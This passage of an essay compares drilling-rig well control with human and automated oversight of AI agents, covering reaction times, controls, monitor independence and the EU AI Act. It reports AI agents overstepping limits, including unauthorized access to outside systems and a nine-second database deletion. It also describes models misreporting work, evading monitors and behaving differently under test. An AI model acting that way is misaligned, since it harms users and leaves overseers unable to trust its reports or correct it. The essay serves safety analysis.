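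The lesson applies much less once the well or the agent has been stopped. A drilling crew then has one main job, bringing the kick out of the well, but the user of an agent may have to restore a backup, reverse payments or warn customers whose data has leaked. No single exercise prepares people for all of these, so a company has to choose a few to practise.

### Speed

Johnsen and Park estimate that people need 2 to 10 minutes to handle an unexpected situation. The 10-minute figure comes from the alarm guideline EEMUA 191, under which an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. The 2-minute figure comes from US Airways Flight 1549, which hit birds, lost all engine power and landed on the Hudson River. Its pilots took two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and Park consider exceptionally fast.

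These figures are rough, since one comes from a workload guideline and the other from a single flight. They still suggest that designers shouldn't rely on a person to stop a system that can do serious harm in less than two minutes. The kick in the earlier example left the crew 10 minutes, well above that threshold, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

The lessons about quicker takeovers don't apply to actions like that deletion, where only limits set in advance can help. They still apply to slow damage, such as a month of wrong invoices, where most of the difficulty is noticing the damage.

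### Trained crews and ordinary users

Drillers need a well control certificate and work in a crew, whereas anyone can start an AI agent, often while working alone. Most users will never take a course, so lessons about training apply less to agents, while lessons about design apply more.

Johnsen and Park rank remedies by the "hierarchy of controls", a standard safety method that prefers removing a hazard to telling people to be careful. For an agent that might delete a customer database, the first four levels could be:

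1. **Elimination.** The agent has no access to the database.
2. **Substitution.** It works on a copy.
3. **Engineering controls.** Software blocks deletions.
4. **Administrative controls.** The company tells users to read every approval prompt.

The last level is protective equipment, such as helmets. A backup arguably belongs there because it only limits the damage, though it is probably more reliable than the fourth remedy.

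### One fault in many copies

A good record justifies less trust in AI agents than in well equipment, because a long period without failures is weak evidence against a fault that all copies of an agent share. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 rigs have kick detectors, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. About 10 fail each year. Now suppose 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes it fail at all of them. The average is still 10 failures a year, but they come 1,000 at a time, after many years with none.

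A shared fault can also lie in the environment in which agents run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in security tests built by the same partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected them to the real internet.

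Sharing near misses matters more for AI agents than for wells. A near miss at one company is a warning to everyone who uses the same model, and the developer may be able to correct every copy with one update. Rigs differ more from each other, so a record from one is less useful for predicting problems on another.

### A well doesn't adapt to its supervisor

Unlike gas in a well, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. The model also writes much of the text from which its supervisor learns what it did, whereas a driller's readings come from a separate instrument, the flow meter.

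A model can misreport its work without a human-like motive. Developers train models partly by rewarding results that a grader approves of. If the grader can't distinguish a finished task from a convincing report of one, training can reinforce convincing reports. Similarly, if developers train a model to set off fewer warnings from a monitor, it may learn to avoid the warnings rather than the behaviour that triggers them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) treats monitoring without encouraging evasion as a separate problem.

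A June progress report by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, charts incidents with agents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. An agent that oversteps openly is easier to supervise because the supervisor can see what it did in the log, whereas a deceptive agent can cause the supervisor to misread the log.

So far, models don't seem to be very good at hiding what they do. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the reasoning text that models produce as they work. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. These findings are compatible, since Rein describes the current situation and the Institute describes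 a trend.

An undetected kick eventually reaches the surface, but an AI agent's false report may never be discovered. This limits what we can learn from known incidents involving agents, because they don't include any that were successfully hidden.

Testing a model before release has a related weakness. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was that the model's awareness of being tested may weaken the test results. If a model can tell a test from real work, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real work. Equipment tests on a rig don't have this problem, because a valve can't detect that it is being tested.

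#### How much monitoring can be relied on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In October, METR's researchers examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

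This is a bit like calling a well safe because the pressure in the rock is low, without having much confidence in the blowout preventer. The well may be safe, but that gives little reason to expect the next, deeper well to be safe too.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. The *Risk Report* describes safeguards as "likely" to prevent catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment that are known or limited to certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had an unknown flaw that affected everything it did. Anthropic thinks a severe flaw of that kind is very unlikely.

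This makes it more important for supervisors to have independent records that the agent cannot alter. Rein recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and protecting the systems that record its actions as carefully as other security systems. For example, a company could compare an agent's report of its payments with the bank's statement.

### People or automatic monitors

One view is that people are such poor fallbacks that oversight should move to automatic monitors and built-in limits. Considerable evidence supports this. In the planted-command experiment, the automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. People also can't keep up with the volume. When Anthropic looked for more incidents like the four above, it scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of a model's work), and the first stage flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude. Reviewing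 those at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. OpenAI likewise has four automatic layers of checking before human responders get involved.

However, the same search also shows how monitors fail. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The AI-assisted search that selected those transcripts had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The need to show records to an outsider exposed this gap, because Anthropic discovered the missed set, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A supporter of automation could reply that the remedy was more automation, since the wider scan found all four incidents and no others as severe.

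Monitors may also share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. According to AISI, it is typical to use one frontier AI agent to monitor another. Suppose a first check misses 11 of 100 dangerous commands. The number that get past a second check depends heavily on how independent it is:

| Second check | Dangerous commands that get through |
|---|---|
| A monitor with the same miss rate and unrelated errors | About 1 |
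| A person who refuses 5% of what the first check missed | About 10 |
| A monitor with exactly the same blind spots | 11 |

The testers refused 5% of the commands that the automatic check missed. A second automatic monitor would do far better than a person if it were independent of that check, and slightly worse if it were identical to it. We don't know where real pairs of monitors fall between these extremes. Companies should measure this, because the case for replacing people depends on it.

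The opposing view is that people must keep real authority and enough understanding to use it. Saghafian and colleagues describe oversight as active management, which includes the power to reverse the system's decisions and adjust its settings. They note that human operators are ultimately responsible for the consequences, even when they are less involved in what the system does. Their review covered 12 articles, many on cars and ships, and is more an argument about what oversight should be than evidence that it works.

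Johnsen and Park prefer the term "meaningful human control" because it covers the whole system, including its design, staffing and training. They argue that the system must fit normal human limits and that nobody should blame operators who had only a few minutes to understand a new situation.

Authority is of little use if people exercise it too late. In an incident at OpenAI that Rein cites, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run did not end until two and a half hours after that. At a hypothetical rate of one action every ten seconds, an agent would take 900 more actions in that time. There may have been good reasons for the delay, but the monitor could have paused the run, much as automated well control shuts in a well, and let a person decide whether to resume it.

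The two views conflict less if people control the system rather than each action. A person can't usefully approve 100,000 commands but can decide which accounts an agent may use, when a monitor should stop it, and whether to automate the task. The views still conflict over knowledge, because people who leave all the checking to monitors may eventually understand too little to judge whether the monitors work.

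### What the law asks

Norwegian offshore rules and the EU's AI Act both require companies to make human supervision possible, but the Norwegian rules are more concrete and already apply.

According to Johnsen and Park, Norway's management regulations require companies to use ISO 11064, a standard for designing control rooms around the people who work in them. Oil companies also have a "see-to" duty to make sure their contractors work safely, which Equinor seems to have breached on Transocean Enabler. Havtil's audits and orders show that the rules also require that drillers can process alarms in time and that crews know their rig's own systems.

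Concrete rules don't guarantee compliance. When the regulator audited alarms in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks. Still, Johnsen and Park cite a 2015 study that found that requiring human-factors methods by law had a permanent effect on companies' willingness to consider them.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. As Saghafian and colleagues summarize it, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, detect and address problems, avoid relying on it too much, and stop or change its operation. Oversight measures must match the risk and context. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, but one that repairs a shop's website probably wouldn't, so Article 14 may not cover most everyday use of agents.

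Nor does Article 14 apply yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

One reason for the delay is that technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. Companies that follow these standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Until a standard for oversight appears, companies and inspectors must work out for themselves what Article 14 means in practice. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock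 and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU mostly gave itself more time.

The table lists suggested checks for an inspector under each set of rules. They are based on the drilling audits, Johnsen and Park's checklist and the experiments with agents, and neither law includes all of them.

| Subject | Norwegian offshore rules | Article 14, for a high-risk AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for attention | A year of alarm counts, compared with the company's limits | How often users refuse harmless planted commands |
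| Interface | Whether drillers in a user test can see the state of the well and the active mode at a glance | Whether users can see the active mode and check the agent's results without relying on its summary |
| Competence | Training records for the rig's own systems, including those of temporary staff | Whether the people responsible can explain the system's limits and find a planted error |
| Intervention | A timed manual shut-in on a simulator | A timed stop from the device the supervisor normally uses, with a check for actions still running |
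| Division of responsibility | Evidence that the oil company checked its contractor | Which safeguards the supplier built in and which it left to the customer |

Checking whether an agent reports honestly is much harder than checking a flow meter, which an inspector can test by sending a known amount of mud through it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly verify.

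Outside checks also depend more on companies' cooperation in AI than in drilling. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Havtil audited every driller's cabin on the Norwegian shelf and could order companies to fix the problems it found. Even without a test for an agent's honesty, an inspector with similar powers could check whether the agent has permission to change its own log.
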